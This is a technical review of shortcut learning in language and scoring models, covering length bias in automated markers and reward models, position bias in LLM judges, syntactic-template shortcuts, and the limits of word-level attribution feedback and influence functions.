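The fine-tuned marker's scores follow word count much more closely than the examiners' marks do. Examiners' marks contain random variation that a model's scores lack, and this alone could raise the model's correlation with many properties. The last column, the recognizer's confidence in the words it transcribed, is a control for this, and the marker's correlation with it is almost the same as the examiners'. Qwen agreed with the examiners about as well as ModernBERT did while depending less on length, so ModernBERT probably learned much of its reliance on length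 from fine-tuning.

A second marker, which worked from the audio, showed the same pattern. Its scores correlated with speaking time at 0.705, compared with 0.450 for the examiners' marks.

Learners could exploit this by talking for longer. Gao, Gales and Knill cite an earlier attempt to fool an automatic essay scorer, in which the most successful essay repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. The scorer gave it the highest possible score, but a human reader gave it the lowest.

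To reduce the reliance, they trained the markers to minimize

L = −ρ(ŷ, y) + λ ρ(ŷ, z)

The first term rewards agreement with the examiners, and the second penalizes agreement with word count or speaking time. With λ at about 0.13, the text marker's correlation with word count fell to the examiners' level, and its marks remained competitive. Larger values of λ reduced the correlation further but made the marks less accurate. The target was the examiners' level rather than zero, because a marker that ignored length completely would also depart from their judgment.

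### Reward models that prefer longer answers

A reward model gives a score to an answer from a chatbot. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people, or some substitute for people, have chosen the better one. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If R₁ and R₂ are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the probability that the first is the better one is

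P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable. If the chosen answers are longer on average, adding a small bonus for each word improves the fit, even when length was not the reason for the choices.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) documents the effect on three datasets. Always picking the longer answer matched the recorded preference in 55.7% of pairs from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, 59.6% of pairs from a technical forum and 63.1% of pairs of synthetic dialogue. The reward models amplified these mild tendencies, and the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The models had low confidence on most training pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

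They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, a chatbot trained on this formula beat its starting version in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for one trained on the learned reward. On the dialogue data, the two won 64% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and might have favored longer answers, so the researchers added a control that picked the longest of eight answers from the starting version. It won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on the dialogue data, even though its answers were longer than those of the chatbot trained on the formula. A bias toward length in the judges therefore does not explain the whole result.

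Newer reward models can have the opposite fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics, where an answer's correctness does not depend on its length. Each question had three answers: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a padded version of the correct one (477). A model without a length bias would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

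| Reward model | Prefers correct answer (%) | Prefers padded correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did no better than chance until padding made the correct answer longer. The other four chose an incorrect answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

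The direction of the correlation between reward and length may also depend on the material. On RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B's rewards correlated positively with length (0.267), although the longer answers there may also be better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) presents evidence that balancing training data by length can lower overall accuracy and more than double the errors on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

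### The place of an answer in a list

Developers often use a language model as a judge, showing it a question and two answers and asking which answer is better. A judge with a position shortcut chooses partly by the order of the answers, for example by favoring whichever comes second, so swapping the two answers can change its verdict.

Some data directly reward a preference for the first answer. RewardBench, a widely used collection of preferred and rejected answers, originally put the preferred answer first every time (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, *Reliability without Validity*, 2026). A judge trained on pairs in that order could get a perfect score without reading them. It is less clear where general-purpose models acquire the preference, because the studies that measure it test finished models.

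The standard test swaps the answers and asks again. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, write c_AB for the answer chosen when A comes first and c_BA for the answer chosen when B comes first. The verdict has flipped if

c_AB ≠ c_BA

Four small judges compared 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where the answers in each pair differ in objective correctness. Swapping the order of the answers flipped between 31.5% and 50.4% of the verdicts. Verdicts can also change at random, so the judges repeated 100 pairs in the original order as a control. None of those verdicts changed, while swapping the same pairs changed 19 to 47 of them, depending on the judge.

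Other recent tests found similar rates. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and the best judge did so 24.4%of the time.

A flip does not reveal which slot the judge prefers, or whether it has a general preference at all. A judge that tossed a coin for each new prompt would flip half the time without favoring either slot. Norman and colleagues therefore also measured

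|P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

over pairs shown in both orders. The result is 0 if each slot wins equally often and 0.5 if one slot always wins. Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one slot won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. The researchers had turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so the figures may not apply to judges that reason first.

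Qwen 3 8B also had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, meaning it almost always gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated. Developers who check a judge only this way would consider it one of the best.

Results also vary with the material. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of paired summaries from SummEval, a set of text summaries, and the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons. The model chose the second slot both times in 794 of these and the first slot both times in one. Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of only 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge*, order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict in only 142 comparisons, and its preference for the second slot was weaker.

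One reason for the variation is that position matters most when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This may help explain why the median flip rate in Norman and colleagues' tests rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench. But two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less often on JudgeBench, perhaps because they could tell which answer was correct.

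Bias can affect many decisions even when it is low on average. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) covers judges that score answers using a written rubric. The order of the rubric changed which answer ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases, even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge.

The swap test doubles the number of judgments. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict flips from a judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair that would flip and one that would not, their predictor ranked the pair that would flip as riskier 62% to 85% of the time. That could help developers choose which pairs to check, but it is not accurate enough to replace the swap test.

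### Sentence patterns as a clue to the subject

A syntactic template is a frequent sequence of part-of-speech tags, regardless of the words that fill it. For example, "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most training questions with this template ask for a country, a model can learn to answer with a country whenever a question follows the template. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same tags but no meaning.

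The training data reward the shortcut when a template τ is much more common in one domain d, or subject area, than in the data as a whole:

P(τ | d) ≫ P(τ)

By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to P(d | τ) ≫ P(d), so seeing the template makes the domain much more likely.

Shaib and colleagues wrote each prompt in five variants to separate the template from the meaning. These are their wordings for the relation between a place and its country, with Paris as the place. The model has to supply "France".

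| Variant | Template | Meaning | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | kept | kept | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonym | kept | kept | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | kept | altered | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
| Disfluent | kept | destroyed | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
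| Paraphrase | changed | kept | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |

The researchers built a synthetic training set from T-REx, a collection of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relation such as country, occupation, author or headquarters location. They gave each relation its own template and kept the wording neutral, because a phrase such as "is located in" would reveal that the answer is a place. They wrote two versions of each template by hand, generated the rest with the language model Claude Sonnet, and checked the results. The final set had 21,606 examples covering 10,225 subjects.

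They fine-tuned the open language model OLMo-2 at sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the in-domain test, each fact appeared with the template of its own relation. In the cross-domain test, it appeared with a template from another domain. For example, Paris might appear with the pattern used for musical or literary genres, but the correct answer was still "France". The table gives the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned versions.

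| Model | Test | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | in-domain | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B | cross-domain | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B | in-domain | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B | cross-domain | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B | in-domain | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B | cross-domain | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

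The 13B model's score on exact prompts fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another domain. If the model had simply memorized that Paris goes with France, it would have given that answer with any template. The smaller models also lost 41 to 51 points, and the versions without instruction tuning behaved similarly, so neither size nor instruction tuning removed the drop.

Antonym prompts keep the sentence pattern but change the meaning. A model guided by meaning should do worse on them, but the models score at most three points lower than on exact prompts, which suggests that they rely on syntax. Paraphrases change the pattern and keep the meaning, and the example above even keeps the words "fundamental association". The 1B model scores 40 points lower on paraphrases than on exact prompts, while the 13B model scores only 10 points lower, so the largest model depends less on the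 familiar pattern, at least within the domain.

One prompt weakens the antonym test, however, because it hardly reverses the original. To "lack a superficial detachment" is a double negative that nearly means "be connected". Other antonym prompts reverse the meaning more clearly, such as one in which the subject "rarely connects to" the object.

The low disfluent scores rule out a purely syntactic explanation. Disfluent prompts have the same tags as the exact ones, so a model that used only the template would score about 0.9 on them, but the actual scores are between 0.13 and 0.24. The models seem to have learned to rely on both the sentence pattern and words that form a sensible statement about a connection. Antonyms provide such words, but random words do not. Language models tend to represent antonyms similarly because they occur in similar contexts, which may explain part of the antonym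 result.

The neutral wording also makes the cross-domain test hard to interpret. When every prompt says only that two things are connected, the template is the only clue to which connection is meant. Given Tarn-et-Garonne, a French department, one model answered "France" with the country template and "river" with the template for the type of thing. The second answer is wrong, but the model may have been using the template as its training data had taught it to. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to use templates when the data make them informative, but it is weaker evidence that they do so when ordinary wording already identifies the subject.

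For that, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of tasks for training models to follow instructions. They could not fully reconstruct which templates each model's training data had paired with which inputs, so they treated a template as in-domain for an input if the model answered the exact prompt correctly, and as cross-domain otherwise. They then tested the other four variants of the prompt. When labeling tweets as positive, negative or neutral, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on in-domain synonym prompts and 0.48 on cross-domain ones. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

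This way of sorting the prompts probably exaggerates the drop. The in-domain group contains only prompts whose exact wording had already worked, so nearly identical wordings are likely to work there too, whatever the reason. Meaning also mattered more than in the synthetic test, since OLMo-2-7B scored only 0.46 on in-domain antonym prompts. Still, some answers ignored the change in meaning. For example, GPT-4o-mini answered that the attitude of a cheerful tweet was positive when asked what the attitude was *not*. Only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on the data in question, and Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models.

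## Why marks on words cannot state these shortcuts

Word-level feedback can fail at three points. The explanation may not show the shortcut, so the person never learns about it. The person may know about the shortcut but be unable to state it. Or the person may state it, but the update may be unable to stop the model from using it.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Someone who has read about HANS already knows that NLI models rely on word overlap, so they would learn little from better highlights, and they would still have only a button for ignoring words. If the program also had a text box, they could type "ignore word overlap", but an attribution penalty needs a target score for each word, so it could not use that instruction.

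Even single-word shortcuts can be hard to see. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) planted some in film reviews, for example by inserting a few neutral adjectives only into positive reviews. Nine graduate students then tried to name the planted words by examining reviews that the trained model had misclassified. When they were shown highlighted words and could also test their own texts, they averaged 31.6% accuracy. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call such faults granular, as distinct from abstract ones such as word overlap.

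### An overlap rule

Imagine an NLI model that only checks word overlap. It outputs 1, meaning entailment, when every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and 0 otherwise. If the premise and hypothesis are both "The actor paid the judge", the model correctly outputs 1. The simplest attribution score for a word is how much deleting it lowers the output.

| Word | Score in the premise | Score in the hypothesis |
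|---|---|---|
| the (either one) | 0 | 0 |
| actor | 1 | 0 |
| paid | 1 | 0 |
| judge | 1 | 0 |

Deleting "actor" from the hypothesis leaves one fewer word to match, so the output stays at 1. Deleting it from the premise leaves "actor" in the hypothesis without a match, so the output drops to 0. "The" scores 0 because each sentence contains it twice.

If the premise is changed to "The judge paid the actor", the hypothesis no longer follows, but the model still outputs 1 and every score in the table stays the same. The highlights show that the model used "actor", "paid" and "judge", but not that it ignored who paid whom. Pezeshkpour and colleagues expected this problem on HANS, where even a perfect attribution method would not reveal the pattern because "all input tokens would be highlighted". *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) makes a similar point about heatmaps, which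 mark words without showing how they are connected.

Adding words can expose the rule when deleting them does not. McCoy and colleagues mention an earlier test that appended "and true is true" to hypotheses, which reduces the overlap but leaves the correct label unchanged. The overlap model would switch from 1 to 0 because "true" is missing from the premise. No one could have highlighted that word in the original sentences, because it was not in them.

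Suppose the person has worked out what is wrong and wants to correct the model on the first pair, where its answer is right for the wrong reason. The only highlighted words are "actor", "paid" and "judge". Marking them as irrelevant would be false, because a competent model, one that understood the sentences, would need them too. "The clerk paid the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", and removing "actor" from the premise leaves out who paid. The competent model would therefore have the same scores on the premise as the overlap model. If the person marks all three words, the attribution penalty adds 3λ to the loss for either model. Marking words in the hypothesis would not penalize the overlap model, because its scores there are already 0. So no set of "irrelevant" marks on this pair gives the competent model a lower penalty than the overlap model.

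In the swapped pair, by contrast, the model's answer is wrong and the person can supply the right label. The labeled example is the useful feedback, because its label already conflicts with the overlap rule. Marks on the words would add nothing about why that label is right.

When a person marks words across the whole dataset, they are asking for a model whose output does not depend on those words. The overlap rule can use any word that two sentences might share, so the model can still apply the rule to any word left unmarked. To exclude the rule completely, the person would have to mark the entire vocabulary, which would also prevent the model from doing the task.

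The other updates fail too. If one of Teso and Kersting's altered copies replaces "actor" with "clerk" only in the premise, the model learns from the unchanged label that "The clerk paid the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge", which is false. If it replaces the word in both sentences, the label is right, but the overlap is still complete and the shortcut still works. Deleting "actor" from all the training data leaves the overlap between the remaining words.

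### A length rule

Suppose a model uses a length shortcut, outputting 1 for any text of at least 100 words and 0 for any shorter text. In a text of 200 words, deleting one word doesn't change the output, so every word gets a deletion score of 0. But in a text of exactly 100 words, deleting any word drops the output to 0, so every word gets a score of 1.

The Shapley value avoids this particular fault by looking at what happens when many words are missing. It comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. For a text, start with no words and add them one at a time in random order, recording how much the model's output changes with each addition. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

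φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [F(Bᵢ ∪ {i}) − F(Bᵢ)]

The sum runs over the n! orders of the n words. Bᵢ is the set of words that come before word i in a given order, and F is the model's output when only the words in a set are present.

Only this way of dividing the credit has all four properties listed in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019). Two of them determine the values in the length example. Symmetry means that words that always make the same difference get the same value. Efficiency means that the values add up to the output for the full text minus the output for an empty one.

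The model only counts words, so any word in the 200-word text could replace any other. All 200 values are therefore equal by symmetry, and they add up to 1 − 0 = 1 by efficiency, so each word gets 1/200, or 0.005. Adding the words in random order gives the same answer, because the output changes only when the hundredth word is added, and each word has a 1 in 200 chance of being hundredth.

These values are correct, but they give the person nothing to mark. Any other 200-word text would get the same values. A reader would see a faint, even tint and might reasonably conclude that the model had used the whole text.

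Marking every word does not work either. With Shapley values as the attribution scores and a target of 0 for each word, the squared penalty on the length rule is

λ × 200 × 0.005² = 0.005λ

A model that relied on only one word would give that word a value of 1 and incur a penalty of λ, 200 times the length rule's penalty. For scores with a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when all the scores are equal, so the length rule incurs the lowest penalty of any model that outputs 1 for this text and 0 for an empty one. The penalty would therefore push a model towards the shortcut that the person wanted to remove. A penalty on absolute values would not favor the length rule, but it would still be at least λ for every model that outputs 1 for this text, including a good one.

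Altered copies also leave the shortcut intact, because swapping one word for another does not change the word count. The other shortcuts that do not depend on particular words remain too. Replacing a noun does not change the syntactic template, and rewording an answer does not change whether it comes first or second.

Shapley values do not help with the overlap rule either. If "the" is always kept in place and an empty hypothesis counts as entailed, the output is 1 both with no content words and with all of them, so the values must add up to 0. A hypothesis word can lower the output if it is added before its match in the premise, and a premise word can raise it if it is added after its match in the hypothesis. Averaging over all orders gives "actor", "paid" and "judge" values of 0.35 each in the premise and −0.35 each in the hypothesis. Swapping "actor" and "judge" in the premise changes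 none of these values.

### Shortcuts planted in real data

The worked examples use models whose rules are known. With a real network, it is hard to tell whether an explanation is right because nobody can look up which words the network used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) solved this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting shortcuts and confirming that the model had learned them.

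The three types of shortcut were all built from artificial tokens. In the single-token type, "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. In the token-in-context type, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair type, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The researchers planted these shortcuts in short film-review sentences, in full film reviews about ten times as long, and in Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. They copied random texts, inserted the tokens at random places, set the labels according to the shortcut, and added the copies to each dataset until it was 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that a single token would not predict the label.

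They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, these models all scored at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. The planted tokens must have determined the predictions, and a faithful explanation should rank them highest.

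The main measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method finds. If D is the set of test texts and k is the number of tokens in the shortcut (one or two), then

precision = (1/|D|) Σ |topₖ ∩ planted| / k

where topₖ is the set of the k words with the highest scores in a text. The table gives each method's precision averaged over the three datasets, for one main configuration of each method.

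| Model | Explanation method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, size | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| BERT | Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM | Gradient, size | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
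| LSTM | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. The "size" version measures the list's overall magnitude, while the "mean" version averages its entries, so positive and negative ones can cancel out. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the word's own numbers and adds up the results. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at many points between a blank text and the real one.

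No method is best for both models. The size of the gradient finds nearly every planted token in BERT but only about half of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Using the mean instead of the size cuts precision on single tokens in BERT from 0.99 to 0.41. Success on single-token shortcuts is also a poor predictor of success on harder ones. Gradient × input finds every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision on token-in-context shortcuts averages 0.60 and is only 0.35 on the long film reviews. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

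Even a highlighting method with perfect precision does not reveal the rule. With the ordered-pair shortcut, "#0" before "#1" and "#1" before "#0" lead to opposite labels, but an ideal method highlights the same two tokens in both cases. The person learns which words matter but has to guess that their order decides the label.

They could still remove this shortcut by marking both tokens, because the artificial tokens have no other use. Word-level feedback can therefore remove some shortcuts it cannot express, provided the task does not need the words involved. Bastings and colleagues mention a real case, a rating such as "3 out of 10" in a film review. The pattern depends on several words in a particular order, but a sentiment classifier would lose little by ignoring all of them. Overlap is harder to remove because it involves the words that carry the meaning.

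Bastings and colleagues left overlap and syntactic cues out of the experiment because, they argue, attribution scores are weights on words, so shortcuts made of words are the natural ones to look for. They doubt that anyone could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights, and they cite earlier work that found such scores were not enough to detect faults beyond the level of words. They add that the scores do not show the model's logic or how its inputs interact. Their precision figures therefore describe the cases best suited to highlights.

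Newer methods have mostly kept the same format. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) identifies the attention heads that respond to a shortcut, but then converts what they do into one score per word. *DBR* (2025), a method for training models to avoid shortcuts, defines the shortcut in a text as the N words with the highest attribution, so a length shortcut would consist of N arbitrary words.

### Marks on pairs of words

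A richer feedback language could let people mark pairs of words, for example to tell the model that "actor" in the premise and "actor" in the hypothesis should not count together. The explanation would then need a score for each pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues start from the second difference:

δᵢⱼF(T) = F(T ∪ {i, j}) − F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T ∪ {j}) + F(T)

Here i and j are two words and T is a set of other words in the text. The formula compares the effect of adding j when i is present with its effect when i is absent. If the two effects are the same, the words do not interact and the result is 0. If a model outputs 1 only when both words are present, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024), a paper on estimating interaction scores, describes a positive value as a sign that the words carry meaningful information together.

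The second difference can depend on T, so Dhamdhere and colleagues average it over all orders of the words, taking T to be the words that come before both i and j. One use they have in mind is checking how a model handles negation. A sentiment model should show an interaction between "not" and "good", and needs fixing if it doesn't. Another use is in question answering, where a good model has to match words in the question with words in the passage.

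We can learn more about the overlap rule from pair scores than from single scores. The results for the actor and the judge, with the same conventions as before, are as follows.

| Pair | Second difference with all other words present | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|
| actor (premise), actor (hypothesis) | 1 | 0.70 |
| actor (premise), judge (hypothesis) | 0 | −0.13 |
| actor (premise), judge (premise) | 1 | 0.13 |
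| actor (hypothesis), judge (hypothesis) | 0 | 0.43 |

The matching words have the highest average, so a person who saw these scores could work out that the model was pairing each hypothesis word with the same word in the other sentence. The person still could not state the fault by marking pairs. A correct inference also has to connect the actor in one sentence with the actor in the other, so marking that pair as irrelevant would forbid a necessary step. The scores are also the same when the judge pays the actor. A pair of words does not show that the actor pays in one sentence and receives in the other.

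*Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* gives the example of the premise "A man is walking" and the hypothesis "A human is walking", which replaces the subject with a more general word. A feature that only checks for "man" in the premise and "human" in the hypothesis would also cover the pair "A man is feeding ducks" and "A man is feeding a human", where "man" is the subject of the premise but "human" is the object of the hypothesis.

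Scores for pairs of words give no information about length. A 200-word text has 19,900 pairs, and by symmetry they all get the same score. Under Dhamdhere and colleagues' averaging, that score is 1/19,900, or about 0.00005. Under an older measure, the Shapley interaction index, it is exactly 0. The second difference for a pair is +1 when 98 other words are present and −1 when 99 are, and the index weights these cases equally, so they cancel out. *KernelSHAP-IQ* explains that the second difference extends to groups of any size, but larger groups don't solve the problem. The text has over 1.3 million groups of three, and they all matter equally to a rule that counts to 100.

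People can also connect whole phrases and name the relation between them. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) presents a dataset of such annotations called SpanEx. Its 7,071 items are 3,865 NLI pairs from SNLI and 3,206 pairs of a claim and its evidence from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For each item, three annotators were given the correct label. They linked spans (continuous stretches of text) in one part to spans in the other and classified each link as a synonym, an antonym or a hypernym, which is a more general term. They linked the largest meaningful phrases and, where possible, smaller units inside them.

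The labels restrict which links make sense. A contradiction needs at least one antonym link, such as the one between "two women" and "two men". For entailment, every part of the hypothesis needs a synonym or a more specific expression in the premise, such as "French dinner" for "dinner". In a neutral pair, the hypothesis must contain something that is more specific than the premise or has no counterpart there.

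A program linked identical words automatically, so the annotators did not have to. In the SNLI part, it added 17,872 links between small units, compared with 10,887 that people drew. Matches between identical words are thus a large part of what supports the correct label, so a general instruction to ignore them would be wrong.

For larger phrases in SNLI, all three annotators drew exactly the same link in about a quarter of cases, rising to about 65% if the spans only had to share a word on each side. For small units, even under this looser comparison, only about 20% of the links came from all three annotators, and 45% came from only one. When all three chose the same spans, they usually agreed on the type of link. A training method that treated every unmarked pair as irrelevant would therefore penalize many valid connections.

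Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether six fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models relied on the links that people had drawn. They removed the linked spans and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell per word removed. For small units, the links relevant to the label always mattered more than randomly chosen pairs of phrases. They also mattered more than pairs of one human-chosen span and one random span, except for entailment in SNLI, which is the label that the overlap shortcut predicts.

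This is evidence that the models used the marked text, but weaker evidence that they used the connection between the two spans. Removing both spans at once measures their combined importance, which could be just as high if the models used each span separately. Calculating the second difference would also require the models' outputs with each span removed on its own.

Links between phrases can express more about the swapped sentences than pairs of words can. An annotator could link the subjects "The judge" and "The actor" as conflicting, but that link describes only one pair of sentences. To teach the model to check who did what in every pair, the annotator would have to draw similar links on many examples and hope that the model generalized from them. Ray Choudhury and colleagues annotated 1,100 training items from each dataset for future work of this kind, but did not train models on the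 links. SpanEx also covers only links between two spans, so it cannot record a pattern that involves three or more, or a property of the whole text. Later methods use written explanations to set the interaction scores that a model should have.

### Marking the right evidence instead

People may be able to weaken a shortcut without naming it by marking the words the model should use. A model that uses those words might rely less on other features, including the shortcut.

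When both sentences are "The actor paid the judge", the right evidence is "actor", "paid" and "judge", and the overlap rule already uses those words. The model's highlights can therefore match the person's perfectly even if the model relies entirely on the shortcut. Training on many examples could still have indirect effects, which only experiments can measure.

Stacey and colleagues trained BERT to attend to the words in human explanations, which helped against one shortcut but gave little evidence of helping against another. The first shortcut is guessing the label from the hypothesis alone, as NLI models often do. Before the extra training, the premise received at most 23% of the attention that the researchers measured in BERT's last layer. When they trained all twelve attention heads in that layer, the share rose to 51%. Their best version, which trained three heads, raised accuracy on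 a set of SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong from 79.36% to 80.15%. This gain was small but statistically reliable, even though nobody had told the model to stop ignoring the premise. The gain on HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap between the two sentences, was not reliable. Paying more attention to the premise need not discourage that shortcut, because a model has to look at both sentences to measure overlap.

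*ER-Test* covers more ways of training models to use human-marked words. When the researchers trained on SNLI pairs and tested on MNLI, the best variant raised the F1 score from 46.15% to 55.26%. They also tested on contrast sets, which pair existing examples with altered versions that have a different meaning. For NLI, the same variant raised accuracy on the altered versions from 43.73% to 52.78%. But the share of examples for which the model got both the original and every altered version right did not improve, going from 16.84% to 16.20%.

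In sentiment analysis, where single words often decide the label, the same measure of consistency rose from 73.90% to as much as 81.76%. This difference from NLI would be expected if marks on words help mainly with tasks that depend on single words. But the NLI contrast set tests many kinds of change, so the difference is not direct evidence about overlap.

Evidence can also be sentences. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave prompted models eight solved examples from ordinary NLI data, with or without a written explanation for each label. People wrote some of the explanations, and ChatGPT wrote the others, either with no examples to follow or with one human-written explanation for each label. The table gives accuracy on HANS in percent.

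| Model | No reasons | Human-written | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, with human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.0 | 56.0 | 51.8 | 58.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.0 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Vicuna 30B | 69.4 | 62.9 | 61.4 | 74.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.7 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.4 | 71.0 | 71.6 | 76.0 |

Human-written reasons lowered accuracy for four of the five models, while reasons that ChatGPT wrote after seeing human examples raised it for all five, by 3.6 to 7.6 points. Good written reasons can therefore improve results on HANS without mentioning overlap, but the effect depends heavily on how they are written. He and colleagues report only overall accuracy on HANS, so some of the gain may come from models rejecting more hypotheses of every kind, as GPT-4o did when its prompt included graphs of the sentences' meaning. A written reason can also state that the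 judge paid the actor and not the other way round. Highlighting "judge", "paid" and "actor" cannot express that, so the improvement supports letting people write sentences more than it supports asking them to mark more words.

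## Feedback through training examples and counterexamples

Labeled examples, such as the swapped sentences about the actor and the judge, can contradict a shortcut that feedback on single words cannot express. People can therefore give feedback by increasing the weight of existing training examples or by adding counterexamples, in which the shortcut is present but points to the wrong label.

### Influence functions

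To choose among existing training examples, a person needs to know which of them led the model to a prediction. Removing an example, retraining the model and comparing the predictions can show this, but doing so for every pair in MNLI would take 392,702 training runs. An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing an example.

Let L(z) be the model's loss on an example z. If a training example z gets slightly more weight, training settles on slightly different parameters, and the loss on a test case changes at the rate

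I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes with each parameter. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss rises as the parameters move. Extra weight on z changes the parameters by −H⁻¹∇L(z), and multiplying this change by the test case's gradient gives the change in the test loss. If the result is negative, more weight on z would lower the test loss, so z is helpful for this test case.

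The Hessian makes this expensive, because it has one entry for every pair of parameters. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FASTIF*, give the cost of computing and inverting it as O(np² + p³) for n training examples and p parameters. For BERT, the table alone would take up about 12 petabytes. Researchers avoid building it by approximating the product h = H⁻¹v, where v is the test case's gradient. They start from h₀ = v and repeat

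hⱼ = v + (I − H)hⱼ₋₁

until the result stops changing. At that point h = v + h − Hh, so Hh = v, as required. Each step only needs the product of H with one list of numbers, which a small batch of training examples is enough to estimate.

Even with this method, Guo and colleagues needed more than two hours per test case to search all of MNLI. FastIF reduces this to about a minute and a half on four graphics processors, mainly by scoring only the 1,000 training examples that the model represents most similarly to the test case. Its scores agree closely with those of the slower method, but the search misses many influential examples, since even the 5,000 nearest included only about 20% of the most influential ones.

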